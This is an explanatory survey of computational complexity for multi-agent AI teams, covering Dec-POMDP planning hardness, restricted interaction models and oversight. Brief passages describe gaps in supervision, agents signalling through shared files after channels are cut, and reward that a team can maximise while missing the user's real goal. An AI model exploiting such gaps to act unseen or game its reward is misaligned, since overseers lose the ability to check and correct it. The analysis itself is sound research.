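# How interaction structure affects planning, verification and oversight of multi-agent AI systems

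## How teams of AI agents are modelled, and what it means to plan for, verify and oversee them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called *agents*, that act in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of that environment and chooses actions that change it for the others. In current systems, the agents are often language models that can run commands, edit files and send messages. Planning the group's behaviour, proving properties of it and supervising it all tend to get harder as the group grows. How much harder depends on which agents affect which others and what information each has. The mathematics used to study these problems is decades older than language models. Marschak and Radner studied one-step team problems in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers in AI and control theory later extended such problems to long sequences of decisions, with robots, sensor networks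 and network protocols in mind.

Suppose three coding agents work as a team. Agent 1 writes an interface for a payments library, listing each function the library will offer with its inputs and outputs. Agent 2 builds a web page that uses this interface, and agent 3 builds a command-line tool that uses it. The web page and the tool don't depend on each other.

The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including the contents of every file, the result of the last test run, and what the customer really wants, which may not be in any file. An *action* might be an edit, a test run or a message. After each round of actions, every agent receives an *observation*, such as the text of a file it opened. A *policy* is a rule that maps each history of an agent's observations to an action, and a *joint policy* is one policy for each agent. The *horizon* is the number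 of decision steps, say fifty. The *shared reward* is the total that all three agents work for, with one point if the web page passes its tests and one if the tool does.

The form of that reward affects which agents depend on each other. With one point per working product, the total is a sum of two parts, one that depends on agents 1 and 2 and one that depends on agents 1 and 3. If the customer instead pays only when *both* products work, agent 2's effort earns nothing whenever agent 3 fails. The reward can then no longer be split into those two parts, and agents 2 and 3 depend on each other even though they never touch each other's code.

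### From one decision-maker to a decentralised team

Suppose first that a single agent does all the work and can read the whole state. Its problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier states and actions. Its policy only has to map each state and time step to an action.

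In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent gets incomplete or noisy observations of the state, and its policy maps histories of observations to actions. It can still compress its history into a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and it updates this belief by Bayes' rule at every step.

When three agents all see the full state, the model is a *multi-agent MDP*. In *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek and Amato (2016) compare it to a single puppeteer who chooses every agent's action at once. The puppeteer has many joint actions to choose from (a thousand if each agent has ten actions), but coordination is not a problem because the central plan can be split into a separate policy for each agent.

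That stops working when the agents see different things. Agent 2 cannot update a belief in the ordinary way, because the next state depends on all three actions and it observes only its own. It would have to predict what agents 1 and 3 will do. Their actions depend on what they have seen and on their policies, which the planner is still choosing. Oliehoek and Amato note that there is no known general way to compress an agent's individual history without giving up optimality.

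This is the *decentralised* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; work dating from 2000) defines it and a special case, the *Dec-MDP*, in which the agents' pooled observations determine the state exactly, although each agent alone has a partial view. If the three coding agents each see one directory, and the directories together contain everything relevant, the team is a Dec-MDP. If the customer's unstated wishes are also relevant, the team is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. All of these models assume one common reward. If each agent has its own reward, the problem becomes a game, and there may be no single best joint policy.

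Formally, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨D, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, h, b₀⟩. The right-hand column below largely follows the version for language-model agents in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026).

| Part | Meaning | For language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| D | the agents, 1 to n | model instances with their instructions and tools |
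| S | the states | files, servers and task progress, plus whatever the user has not revealed |
| A | joint actions, one action per agent | one generated response each, including tool calls and messages |
| T | probability of each next state, given state and joint action | how files, servers and people react |
| Ω | joint observations | the prompts that the agents receive |
| O | probability of each joint observation, given joint action and new state | the software that decides which text reaches which agent |
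| R | the shared reward | tests passed, or a grader's score |
| h | the horizon | the limit on turns |
| b₀ | probability of each starting state | the range of tasks and starting repositories |

In this translation, Chen and colleagues split the state into a part that the system can access and a part hidden with the user. They compute the reward only from the accessible part and the actions, so a team can score perfectly while missing what the user wanted. They define an action as any string of tokens up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, too many for any method that enumerates actions. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) avoids this problem by using a short menu of structured actions such as "plan", "unit-test" and "repair", but this describes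 what agents do in less detail.

The model also fits these systems imperfectly in other ways, and T is probably the worst mismatch. Classical planning takes the transition probabilities as given, but nobody can write down the probability that a particular edit breaks a particular test. Developers therefore train the agents by trial and error, or write instructions without knowing whether they will work. Classical policies also use an agent's whole history, whereas a language model's context window holds a limited amount of text.

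The set of agents may also change during a run. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists seven differences between language-model teams and the classical setting, including free-form messages, agents that run asynchronously for hours, and agents that other agents create mid-run. For example, Moonshot reports that it trained an *orchestrator* (an agent that assigns work to others and combines their results) for its Kimi K2.5 model that can start up to 100 sub-agents. Zhang's "dynamic-Dec-POMDP" lets the set of agents change over time and adds actions that create and remove them. Zhang presents it as bookkeeping and offers no new theorems. The classical model is the special case in which no agent is added or removed, so the extended model is at least as hard to solve in the worst case. Existing hardness proofs therefore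 still apply, though algorithms and guarantees designed for a fixed team may not.

### Who affects whom, and who talks to whom

An *interaction graph* has one node per agent and an edge wherever one agent's actions can affect another's situation or reward. The coding team's graph has edges 1–2 and 1–3. A *communication topology*, by contrast, is the pattern of permitted message channels. *MOC* (2026) defines it as a directed graph in which an edge from one agent to another means that information flows in that direction. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four typical forms from earlier work: layered, centralised, decentralised, and a shared pool of messages.

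The communication topology does not always match which agents affect each other's work. If all three coding agents share one group chat, the topology is complete, but agents 2 and 3 have no effect on each other's work as long as they ignore the chat. The reverse case causes more trouble. If agents 2 and 3 have no channel between them but can both edit the file that lists the project's dependencies, either can break the other's build, and a diagram of the messages would show no line between them.

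Shared resources also make agents depend on each other. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes two agents on a broadcast channel that carries one message per time step. If both send, the messages collide and the team earns nothing, so each agent's best action depends on what the other does, even though they exchange no plans. A rate-limited tool or a shared spending cap works the same way. Suppose twenty agents, instead of two, build on agent 1's interface. The interaction graph is a star with 20 edges, about as sparse as a connected graph can be (its induced width, a standard measure of entanglement, is 1). If all 21 agents also share a budget that can run out, each agent's spending affects every other agent's options, so the graph has all 210 possible edges.

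Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that agents working in parallel on one code repository, server cluster or document interact as soon as two of them change shared state. Separate assignments only partly prevent conflicts. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), a manager agent gives each engineer agent its own set of files, but conflicts can still arise because the engineers may read or edit a common utility outside their sets. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which one sub-agent set up a test file for its Markdown work, another replaced the file at the same path for its JSON work, and the first carried on with the wrong file without noticing. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) extends the concern to incompatible plans, stale memories and inconsistent permissions, which an ordinary comparison of file versions would not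 catch.

An edge of this kind can also carry information. Oliehoek and Amato give the example of one agent marking a blackboard and another observing the mark, which counts as communication in a Dec-POMDP even without a message channel. Two agents may therefore still be able to signal to each other after the channel between them is removed from the topology.

### What the complexity classes mean

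Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. It mostly works with yes/no questions, so the planning problem becomes deciding, for a given Dec-POMDP, horizon and number K, whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least K over that horizon.

*P* contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means something like n² or n³ steps for an input of length n. *NP* contains those where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only one look to check. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. *PSPACE* allows any amount of time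 but only polynomial memory. *EXP* allows exponential time, such as 2ⁿ.

*NEXP* is to EXP what NP is to P. A proposed solution to a problem in NEXP may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. A joint policy is an example. If three coding agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then at horizon three each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. Its policy is a table with seven entries, one action for each history. There are 2⁷ = 128 such tables, so the three agents have about two million joint policies. At horizon five each table has 31 entries, and there are about 10²⁸ joint policies. The size of the table grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of possible tables grows doubly exponentially.

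Each class in the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the ones before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation, so it is among the hardest in the class. Over a finite horizon, planning is P-complete for an MDP, PSPACE-complete for a POMDP and, as Bernstein and colleagues proved, NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. NEXP is provably larger than P, so an NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. Planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable even for a single agent with partial observations.

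All of these are *worst-case* statements, meaning that they concern the hardest inputs of each size. An NEXP-complete problem can have many easy instances, perhaps including the three-agent team. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, worst-case difficulty is often a more reliable measure than average difficulty unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about which inputs are likely. Those assumptions are hard to defend for real deployments of agents.

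### Three tasks with different questions

*Planning* means determining whether a joint policy that does well exists, and finding it. *Verification* means checking whether every behaviour a given system could produce satisfies a stated property, for instance that no agent ever writes to the live payments database. *Oversight* means that a person or program observes the agents while they run or afterwards, judges what they did, and can correct or stop them.

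A hardness result for planning does not automatically apply to verification and oversight. Oliehoek and Amato show that fixing the joint policy turns a Dec-POMDP into a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between situations with set probabilities and without any choices. This removes the search over policies, which is the source of the doubly exponential count. The chain can still be enormous, because each situation in it includes the observation histories of all the agents. And if the fixed policies are large neural networks, nobody has the probabilities in explicit form.

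A good plan is not necessarily safe, because expected reward is an average over runs. A joint policy can have the highest average and still corrupt the database in one run in a thousand. Satisfying a safety property does not make a plan good either, since three agents that do nothing satisfy the database property.

The choice of property to verify matters as much as the proof. *S-Bus* (2026) presents software that coordinates agents' changes to shared text. It targets a fault in which two agents read the same version of an item and both commit changes to it, the second without rereading the item after the first commit. A model checker, a program that explores all reachable states of a design, covered 20,763,484 states of a small configuration. This provides a useful guarantee about version numbers, but not about whether the resulting text is coherent. *S-Bus* treats coherence as a separate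 question, which depends on the language model and needs experiments.

Oversight differs from both planning and verification. It is easier than planning in one respect, because a reviewer can recognise a broken build without knowing the best way to write the code. But the reviewer has limited time and a partial view, and some actions take effect before anyone can look at them. Lyu and colleagues stress this about agents on live systems, where a write takes effect as soon as it executes. In the Markdown case, a reviewer who read only the first sub-agent's transcript would have found reasonable steps and no sign of the swapped file, so the edge missing from the diagram is also a gap in supervision. A supervisor that can halt any agent also changes the interaction graph, because its actions affect every agent's situation. With a supervisor, the sparse three-agent team gains a fourth node with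 an edge to each of the others.

### What proofs, experiments and case reports can show

A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Whether a deployment meets them has to be checked empirically, and the assumption that transition probabilities are known usually fails for language-model teams. An experiment can isolate the effect of one factor, such as topology, if researchers vary it while holding the model, tasks and token budget fixed. The result has only been shown for the models and tasks tested, and models change within months.

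Reports from real use show what happens at a scale no laboratory reproduces, but they are weak evidence about causes. Zhang treats company technical reports as evidence about training only where they disclose it, and product documents mainly as evidence about the form of a deployment. Public records need similar care. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. This is decent evidence that overlap is common, at least in that curated set.

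The same paper reports textual conflicts in 41.7% of replayed pairs of overlapping changes from different agent products, against 19.8% of pairs from the same product. Some of this gap may come from differences between repositories, since different repositories use different products. Among the 60 repositories with pairs of both kinds, the gap was smaller (43.3% against 28.3%), and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 if mixing products had no effect. The paper does not claim that mixing products increases conflicts.

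## Worst-case proofs: how hard joint planning is, and which limits on interaction make it easier

With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 2^T − 1 observation histories over a horizon of T steps, and so 2^(2^T − 1) deterministic policies. A second agent of the same kind squares the number. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, lists the values for short horizons:

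| Horizon | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Over T steps, n agents with |A| actions and |Ω| observations each have |A| raised to the power n(|Ω|^T − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) joint policies. The exponent is proportional to the number of agents, but each extra step multiplies it by roughly |Ω|, so by this count long runs are worse than large teams. With only two possible observations and a horizon of fifty steps, a single agent's policy has about 10¹⁵ entries and would take about 140 terabytes to store at one bit per entry.

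A large count doesn't prove that a problem is hard, though. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning actions to states at every step, but planners still solve it quickly. They work backwards from the last step and choose the best action for each state separately, so they never compare whole policies. An algorithm by Hansen and colleagues, which Allen describes in detail, also works backwards to build policies for a Dec-POMDP. It discards a policy if, whatever the state and whatever the other agents plan to do, some other policy does at least as well. This can remove many policies, but Allen reports that the algorithm often handles only a few steps, even on very simple problems.

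That still leaves the hope that somebody will find a much better algorithm. Ruling this out takes a proof about all algorithms.

### Why two agents are enough

In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents is NEXP-complete, but left the two-agent case open. Bernstein and colleagues proved that case in 2002, so two agents are enough to make planning NEXP-complete in both Dec-MDPs and Dec-POMDPs.

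The easier half of the proof shows that the problem is in NEXP. The algorithm guesses a joint policy and writes it down as a table of exponential size. Once the policy is fixed, the team behaves like a single agent that receives everyone's observations. The algorithm can then go through the exponentially many observation sequences, compute the belief each one leads to, and add up the expected reward. The argument needs a limit on the horizon, and Bernstein and colleagues require fewer steps than there are states. Without a limit, an input could specify a horizon of 2¹⁰⁰ in about a hundred binary digits, and the policy table would be doubly exponential in the length of the input.

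The harder half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues translate *tiling*, a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, into a planning problem for two agents. A tiling puzzle consists of a board size n, a set of tile types, and lists of which pairs may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. The question is whether tiles of these types can fill the n × n board so that every neighbouring pair is allowed and the top-left square holds a particular type, t₀. The puzzle is so hard because n is written in binary. Writing 1,024 takes only eleven binary digits, but a board of that size has more than a million squares.

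In the translated problem, the environment picks two squares at random, one bit at a time. It shows the first square's coordinates only to agent 1 and the second square's only to agent 2. Each agent then names a tile type and the run ends. The reward is 0 if the answers pass these four checks, and −1 otherwise:

- If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the first square is the top-left corner, the first tile must be t₀.
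- If the first square is directly to the left of the second, the pair of tiles must be on the side-by-side list.
- If the first square is directly above the second, the pair must be on the other list.

For n = 1,024, picking the squares takes 40 steps, because there are two squares with two coordinates each and ten bits per coordinate.

An agent's policy must specify an answer for every square the agent might see, so the policy is a complete tiling of the board. If a consistent tiling exists, both agents can use it and pass every check. Conversely, if a joint policy has an expected reward of 0, its answers pass the checks for every pair of squares. Passing the first check means that the two agents use the same tiling, and passing the other three means that this tiling is consistent. An algorithm that could decide whether the team can expect a reward of at least 0 would therefore also solve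 the tiling puzzle.

A small example shows why it matters that neither agent knows what the other has seen. Suppose there are two tile types, A and B, and t₀ is A. The only pair allowed side by side is A on the left and B on the right. Each type may sit above itself. A board four squares wide has no consistent tiling, because nothing may sit to the right of a B.

If both agents could see both squares, they would still pass every time by answering A and B when the first square is directly to the left of the second, and A twice otherwise. When each agent sees only its own square, they cannot always pass. For a square in the second column, agent 1 has to answer A in case agent 2 sees the next square to the right, and agent 2 has to answer B in case agent 1 sees the next square to the left. If both see the same second-column square, their answers differ and they fail the first check.

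The proof also requires the translation to stay small. A state that recorded both squares would need about 10¹² values for n = 1,024, so the state keeps a running comparison instead. The environment alternates between the two squares as it picks bits, starting with the least significant. Two coordinates are equal if each pair of bits matches. Adding one to a binary number turns any 1s at the end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so a simple automaton can check whether one coordinate is exactly one more than the other as the bits arrive. The number of states then grows only as a power of log n, which is polynomial in the length of the puzzle's description.

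This version doesn't work for a two-agent Dec-MDP, because neither agent can see the running comparison and their pooled observations don't reveal the state. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a third agent that sees everything but has only one action and affects nothing. The two-agent proof, which Allen sets out step by step, delays the comparison until after the agents have answered. Before showing each agent its square, the environment fixes one bit of that square's coordinates and reveals it only to the other agent. After naming their tiles, both agents repeat their squares' coordinates bit by bit for the environment to compare. An agent that repeats a bit wrongly risks a reward of −1, since it doesn't know which of its bits the environment has kept. For n = 1,024, the procedure takes 44 steps.

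If EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists expect, the result rules out exponential-time algorithms as well as polynomial-time ones. Planning is already NEXP-complete for two agents joined by one edge, which is about the sparsest connected graph there is, so sparsity alone cannot remove the hardness. Bounds based on induced width can at best limit how much computation further agents add.

### Near-optimal plans, endless runs and rival teams

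The tiling proof reveals little about how hard it is to find a joint policy that is almost as good as the best one. On a board with n = 1,024, two random squares are nearly always far apart, and the four checks apply to at most about four draws in a million. A team that always names the same tile would therefore lose less than 0.000004 on average. Getting close to the best possible reward is trivial in this problem, and only deciding whether the team can reach exactly 0 is hard.

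*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) used a different construction to show that some complexity bounds on coordination stay just as high when approximation is allowed. It modelled agents with *multi-prover interactive protocols*, in which a checker questions several parties who can't talk to each other and compares their answers. Theorists can design these protocols so that a false claim fails often, rather than once in a million attempts, and results about approximation need that kind of gap. Allen states that, as a consequence, finding a Dec-POMDP policy within a fixed distance ε of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. A planner that is fast on every Dec-POMDP therefore can't guarantee a near-optimal plan on every one, though it may still produce good plans on many.

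Planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable even for one agent with partial observations. It stays undecidable for a team whose pooled observations reveal the whole state, because adding an idle second agent that sees everything turns any POMDP into a two-agent Dec-MDP. The proof of 2000 uses the same trick. This is less of a problem in practice because a limit on the number of turns makes the horizon finite, and if later rewards are discounted, a long finite plan can come close to the best infinite one.

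Competition makes the finite problem harder. Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, cite a proof by Goldsmith and Mundhenk that the complexity of planning can rise to the class NEXP^NP when teams compete. This class contains the problems that a NEXP procedure could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. Roughly, a team has to judge each candidate plan by the rival team's best reply, and finding that reply takes another search.

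### Which restrictions lower the worst case

Researchers have tried to avoid these results by restricting how agents can affect each other. They usually start by dividing the state into a shared part and one local part per agent. That division alone does not make the worst case easier, because any Dec-POMDP can be written this way. Allen shows this by putting the entire original state in the shared part and giving each agent a local variable that never changes.

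Independence between the parts can make joint planning easier. *Transition independence* means that an agent's next local state depends only on its own local state and action and on the shared part, which no agent can change. *Observation independence* means that what an agent observes depends only on its own action, its own local state and the shared part. *Reward independence* means that the total reward combines separate local rewards, usually by adding them, so that raising any one of them raises the total.

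Allen and Zilberstein list earlier results for these restrictions and add three hardness proofs of their own. All entries below are for finite-horizon Dec-MDPs.

| How agents can still affect each other | Worst case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: transitions, observations and rewards are all independent | P-complete | The problem splits into one ordinary MDP per agent |
| Only through a joint reward | NP-complete | Each agent's policy is short enough to write down and check |
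| Through transitions and observations, with independent rewards | NEXP-complete | One agent's choice can enter another's local state, where a local reward depends on it |
| Through events: something one agent does changes the outcome of certain actions by another | NEXP-complete; in NP if the number of dependencies is O(log \|S\|) | Each dependency can carry a bit from one agent to the other |
| Only by restricting which actions are available to others | NEXP-complete | Availability can carry a bit too |

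The restriction to Dec-MDPs matters for deployments. If the state includes something no agent can see, such as a customer's unstated wishes, even fully independent agents each face a POMDP, and their separate problems are PSPACE-complete rather than solvable in polynomial time.

### Sharing only a reward

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) first proved the NP result for agents linked only by a shared reward. The key step in the proof concerns memory. In a Dec-MDP with independent observations, each agent's own observations must reveal its local state. If an observation fitted two different local states, the other agents' observations could not distinguish them, and the pooled observations would not determine the whole state, as a Dec-MDP requires.

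An agent can therefore act optimally using only its current local state and the time. With 100 local states and fifty steps, its policy has 5,000 entries, compared with 10¹⁵ for the full-history table above. A program can write down a joint policy of this kind and compute its value in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, because it can encode a simpler team decision problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had proved NP-complete.

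Allen's examples include computers that each process a batch of jobs before someone combines the results, and Mars rovers that collect samples separately when a second sample of the same rock is worth less than the first. A customer who pays only if both the web page and the command-line tool work would also qualify as an example, if the agents building them work in separate copies of the repository and each can see everything relevant to its own part. An interaction graph has an edge between these two agents, just as it would if they edited the same files. But planning for two agents is NP-complete when only a reward connects them, and may be NEXP-complete when they can change each other's files. A graph that doesn't distinguish these two kinds of edge therefore omits much of what determines the difficulty.

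NP-complete problems can still take exponential time, so this case also needed a practical algorithm. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, provided one, the *coverage-set algorithm*. It describes the joint reward as a list of bonuses. The team receives bonus c_k if event E_k occurs in agent 1's run and event F_k occurs in agent 2's. Since neither agent affects the other's transitions, the probability of both events is the product of their separate probabilities, and the expected total bonus for policies π₁ and π₂ is

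Σ_k c_k · P(E_k | π₁) · P(F_k | π₂).

From agent 1's side, then, everything that matters about agent 2's policy is contained in the list of probabilities P(F_k | π₂).

Allen gives an example with two delivery agents, x and y, who can each take an item of type a or type b to one of two customers. Customer 1 pays $2 extra for receiving two items, and another $2 if the items are of different types. Suppose also that a delivery to customer 1 otherwise earns $1 and a delivery to customer 2 earns $2. (These last two numbers are added here for illustration.) If agent y brings customer 1 an item of type a with probability p and an item of type b with probability q, then agent x's options are worth:

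- $2 for a delivery to customer 2
- 1 + 2p + 4q dollars for taking item a to customer 1
- 1 + 4p + 2q dollars for taking item b to customer 1

Nothing else about agent y's route affects this choice. Each expression is linear in p and q, so its graph is a plane, and x's best option is the one whose plane is highest at the actual values of p and q. These three options form a *coverage set*, which means that one of them is a best reply whatever y does.

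In a realistic problem, agent x has a huge number of policies, most of which are not the best for any values of p and q. The algorithm finds the useful ones by choosing some values of p and q and solving x's problem as an ordinary single-agent MDP. It then repeats this at the corner points where the planes found so far meet, adding any better policy it finds. When no corner produces a new policy, the set is complete. In the best joint policy, x's half is a best reply to y's half, so it is either in the set or only as good as a policy that is. The algorithm therefore computes y's best reply to each policy in the set and keeps the best pair.

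In the delivery example, the agents earn the most, $6, by taking different items to customer 1. If they had started with customer 2 and taken turns improving their own plans, they would have stayed there and earned $4, because neither gains by switching alone. Searching the whole coverage set avoids this.

The algorithm's running time depends on the number of bonuses, because each one can add another dimension in which planes meet. Allen describes the time as exponential in the length of the bonus list, which is often manageable if few of the agents' events are connected. A badly written list makes the problem look harder than it is. The delivery example needs four entries, one for each combination of items, although two probabilities are enough to plan with. Allen shows that a mathematical-programming method by Petrik and Zilberstein can shorten such lists and never makes them longer. Becker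 and colleagues believed their algorithm was the first to solve a non-trivial class of decentralised MDPs optimally. The NP classification follows from the short policies and doesn't depend on the algorithm.

### How small channels bring the difficulty back

The three new proofs by Allen and Zilberstein all reuse the tiling construction. Each gives a way for a seemingly local reward to depend on one agent's answers.

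When only the rewards are independent, this takes little more than relabelling. The proof counts agent 2's choice of tile as part of agent 1's local state. Agent 1's own reward then depends on how the two tiles compare, and agent 2's own reward depends on neither tile. The total is formally a sum of local rewards, but it penalises the same mistakes as before. Road traffic has the same structure. A city might measure success by adding up a score for each driver's travel time, but each score still depends on the other drivers because they slow each other down. Similarly, rewarding each coding agent for the tests that pass in its own directory doesn't separate the agents' planning problems if other agents' edits can make those tests fail.

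*Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Event-Driven Interactions* (Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2004) introduces the event-driven model. In this model, a *dependency* links an event in one agent's run to certain actions of another agent, and the outcomes of those actions change once the event has happened. For example, agent 2's build might succeed only after agent 1 has published its interface. The model covers much of ordinary project planning, where one task makes another possible or improves its result.

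In the hardness proof, each agent sees its own local state completely and has its own reward. The dependencies copy coordinate bits from one agent's run into the other agent's local state, one bit at a time, and the other agent receives any penalty for repeating a bit wrongly. For n = 1,024, copying the coordinates takes 40 dependencies, and the tile choice adds one more per tile type. Each dependency is trivial on its own. All of them are between the same two agents, so the interaction graph has just one edge, and counting edges would not show how many dependencies there are.

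The last model, from Guo and Lesser, seems to limit interaction even more. Agents have separate states, rewards and transitions, and they can affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein's example is two people who act independently except that they share one rowboat. If one rows across the stream, the other can't. Before 2009, researchers knew only that such problems were NP-hard.

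The new proof uses the availability of actions to pass information between agents. Agent 1 can choose between two actions if agent 2's last bit was 0, and between two different actions if it was 1. Either choice records agent 2's bit in agent 1's own state. A lock on a file or exclusive access to a test server has the same form as the rowboat. One lock doesn't make a deployment intractable, because the proof needs a long sequence of these restrictions whose meaning depends on private information. But the proof does show that we can't generally expect planning to be easy just because agents only compete for a lock.

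### How many dependencies are too many

The event-driven case is the only entry in the table where the amount of interaction changes the complexity class. The problem is in NP if the number of dependencies is O(log |S|), where |S| is the number of states, so doubling the number of states raises the limit by only a constant. The hardness proof uses a number of dependencies that grows polynomially with |S|, and neither result covers growth rates between logarithmic and polynomial.

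Allen and Zilberstein's argument for this result is inconsistent. When they introduce the event-driven model, they say the complexity of solving it is exponential in the number of states and *doubly* exponential in the number of interactions. But in their proof sketch for the O(log |S|) case, they say the coverage-set algorithm takes time exponential in the number of dependencies, and conclude that it runs in polynomial time when that number is logarithmic.

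If k is log₂ |S|, then 2^k equals |S|, which is manageable, but 2^(2^k) equals 2^|S|. For 1,024 states and ten dependencies, 2^k is 1,024 and 2^(2^k) is about 10³⁰⁸. The argument in the sketch fails because the computation required is doubly exponential in k. It would also fail with single exponential growth in k if the computation remained exponential in the number of states.

Allen's thesis repeats the doubly exponential figure but proves membership in NP without using the coverage-set algorithm, so that result doesn't depend on which figure for the algorithm is right. The proof adds one yes/no variable to an agent's local state for each dependency that can affect that agent. With k dependencies, this multiplies the number of states by at most 2^k, which is polynomial in |S| when k is O(log |S|). Policies for the enlarged states are then short enough to write down and check in polynomial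 time, as in the joint-reward case. The thesis doesn't support the sketch's stronger claim that an algorithm finds an optimal policy in polynomial time, and membership in NP doesn't establish it either, because it is compatible with a running time like 2^|S|.

The thesis proof assumes that an agent needs to remember only its local state and the yes/no variables, and this step may need an extra condition. Suppose agent 2 tries its build, finds the interface missing and has to decide when to try again. How likely the interface is to be there now depends on the time since the last attempt, which a yes/no variable doesn't record. Storing a time for each of log |S| dependencies could enlarge the state space by more than any polynomial factor. The NP bound therefore looks more secure for a small, fixed number of dependencies than for a number that grows with the system.

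### What the proofs leave open about typical cases

Allen and Zilberstein stress that their hardness results concern only the worst case. They note that specialised methods had already solved interesting instances of both the event-driven and the restricted-action models in reasonable time, and that optimal planning may well be feasible when there are few dependencies or few ways to affect other agents' options. In 2009 they called average-case difficulty a vital open problem, but doubted it would have a tidy answer because it is often unclear what an "average" planning problem would be.

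Allen's thesis is more pessimistic about problems with no special structure. He writes that worst-case complexity had proved a reliable guide in practice, and that the best exact methods could handle only very small problems, such as two agents with a handful of actions and observations each. This doesn't really conflict with the encouraging results, which came from restricted models where the agents had few ways to affect each other, rather than from general Dec-POMDPs. Both assessments concern *optimal* plans for problems whose probabilities the planner knows. A team of coding agents usually needs only a plan that is good enough, so the failure of exact methods on small test problems isn't much evidence that such a team will fail.

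The tiling instances are also unusual because their two agents need compatible answers to too many questions to list, and neither can tell the other which question it has received. If they could share this freely, as many software agents can, this source of difficulty would disappear.

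## Measuring how sparse an interaction graph is, and what that saves

Planning is already hard with two agents, so a sparse graph can at most keep the computation required from multiplying with each added agent. How much computation it saves depends mainly on one number, which a planner can often calculate from the graph before planning.

Witwicki and Durfee (2011), in *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs*, reach this number by rewriting joint planning as a *constraint optimisation problem*. Such a problem has variables, a list of possible values for each, and cost functions that each depend on only a few of the variables. The solution is the set of values with the lowest total cost. In the planning version, there is one variable per agent, and its possible values are all of that agent's policies. If the team's expected reward is a sum of components,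 the negative of each component becomes a cost function. The *agent scope* of a component is the set of agents whose policies affect it.

Their first example has the same shape as the coding team. Agent 1 finishes tasks that agents 2 and 3 are waiting for, and agents 2 and 3 have no effect on each other. The expected reward is

V = V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₁, π₂) + V₃(π₁, π₃).

For the coding team, V₂ would be the probability that the web page passes its tests, and V₃ would be the same probability for the command-line tool. V₁ could be a charge for agent 1's computing time.

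Suppose each agent has 1,000 policies. Trying every joint policy takes 10⁹ evaluations. *Variable elimination* does the same job one agent at a time:

1. For each of agent 1's policies, try all 1,000 of agent 2's policies and record the best value of V₂. This takes 1,000,000 evaluations and leaves a table with 1,000 entries.
2. Do the same for agent 3 and V₃, which takes another 1,000,000 evaluations.
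3. For each of agent 1's policies, add V₁ to the matching entries in the two tables and keep the best total. This takes 1,000 evaluations.

The total is 2,001,000, about 500 times fewer, and the answer is still exactly optimal. The method works because agent 2's best reply to agent 1 is the same whatever agent 3 does. If V₂ depended on all three policies, step 1 would need a separate best reply for every pair of policies of agents 1 and 3, and the count would go back to about 10⁹.

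The order of elimination also matters. If the planner eliminated agent 1 first, it would have to find agent 1's best policy for every combination of the other two agents' policies, which again takes 10⁹ evaluations.

### Induced width

*Induced width* measures how large these tables have to get. Dechter (2013), in *Bucket elimination*, first published in 1996, gives a definition that uses only the graph. Remove the nodes one at a time. Each time, count the neighbours that the node still has, and then draw an edge between every pair of those neighbours. The largest count along the way is the width of that order, and the graph's induced width is the smallest value that any order achieves. (Another name for it is *tree-width*.)

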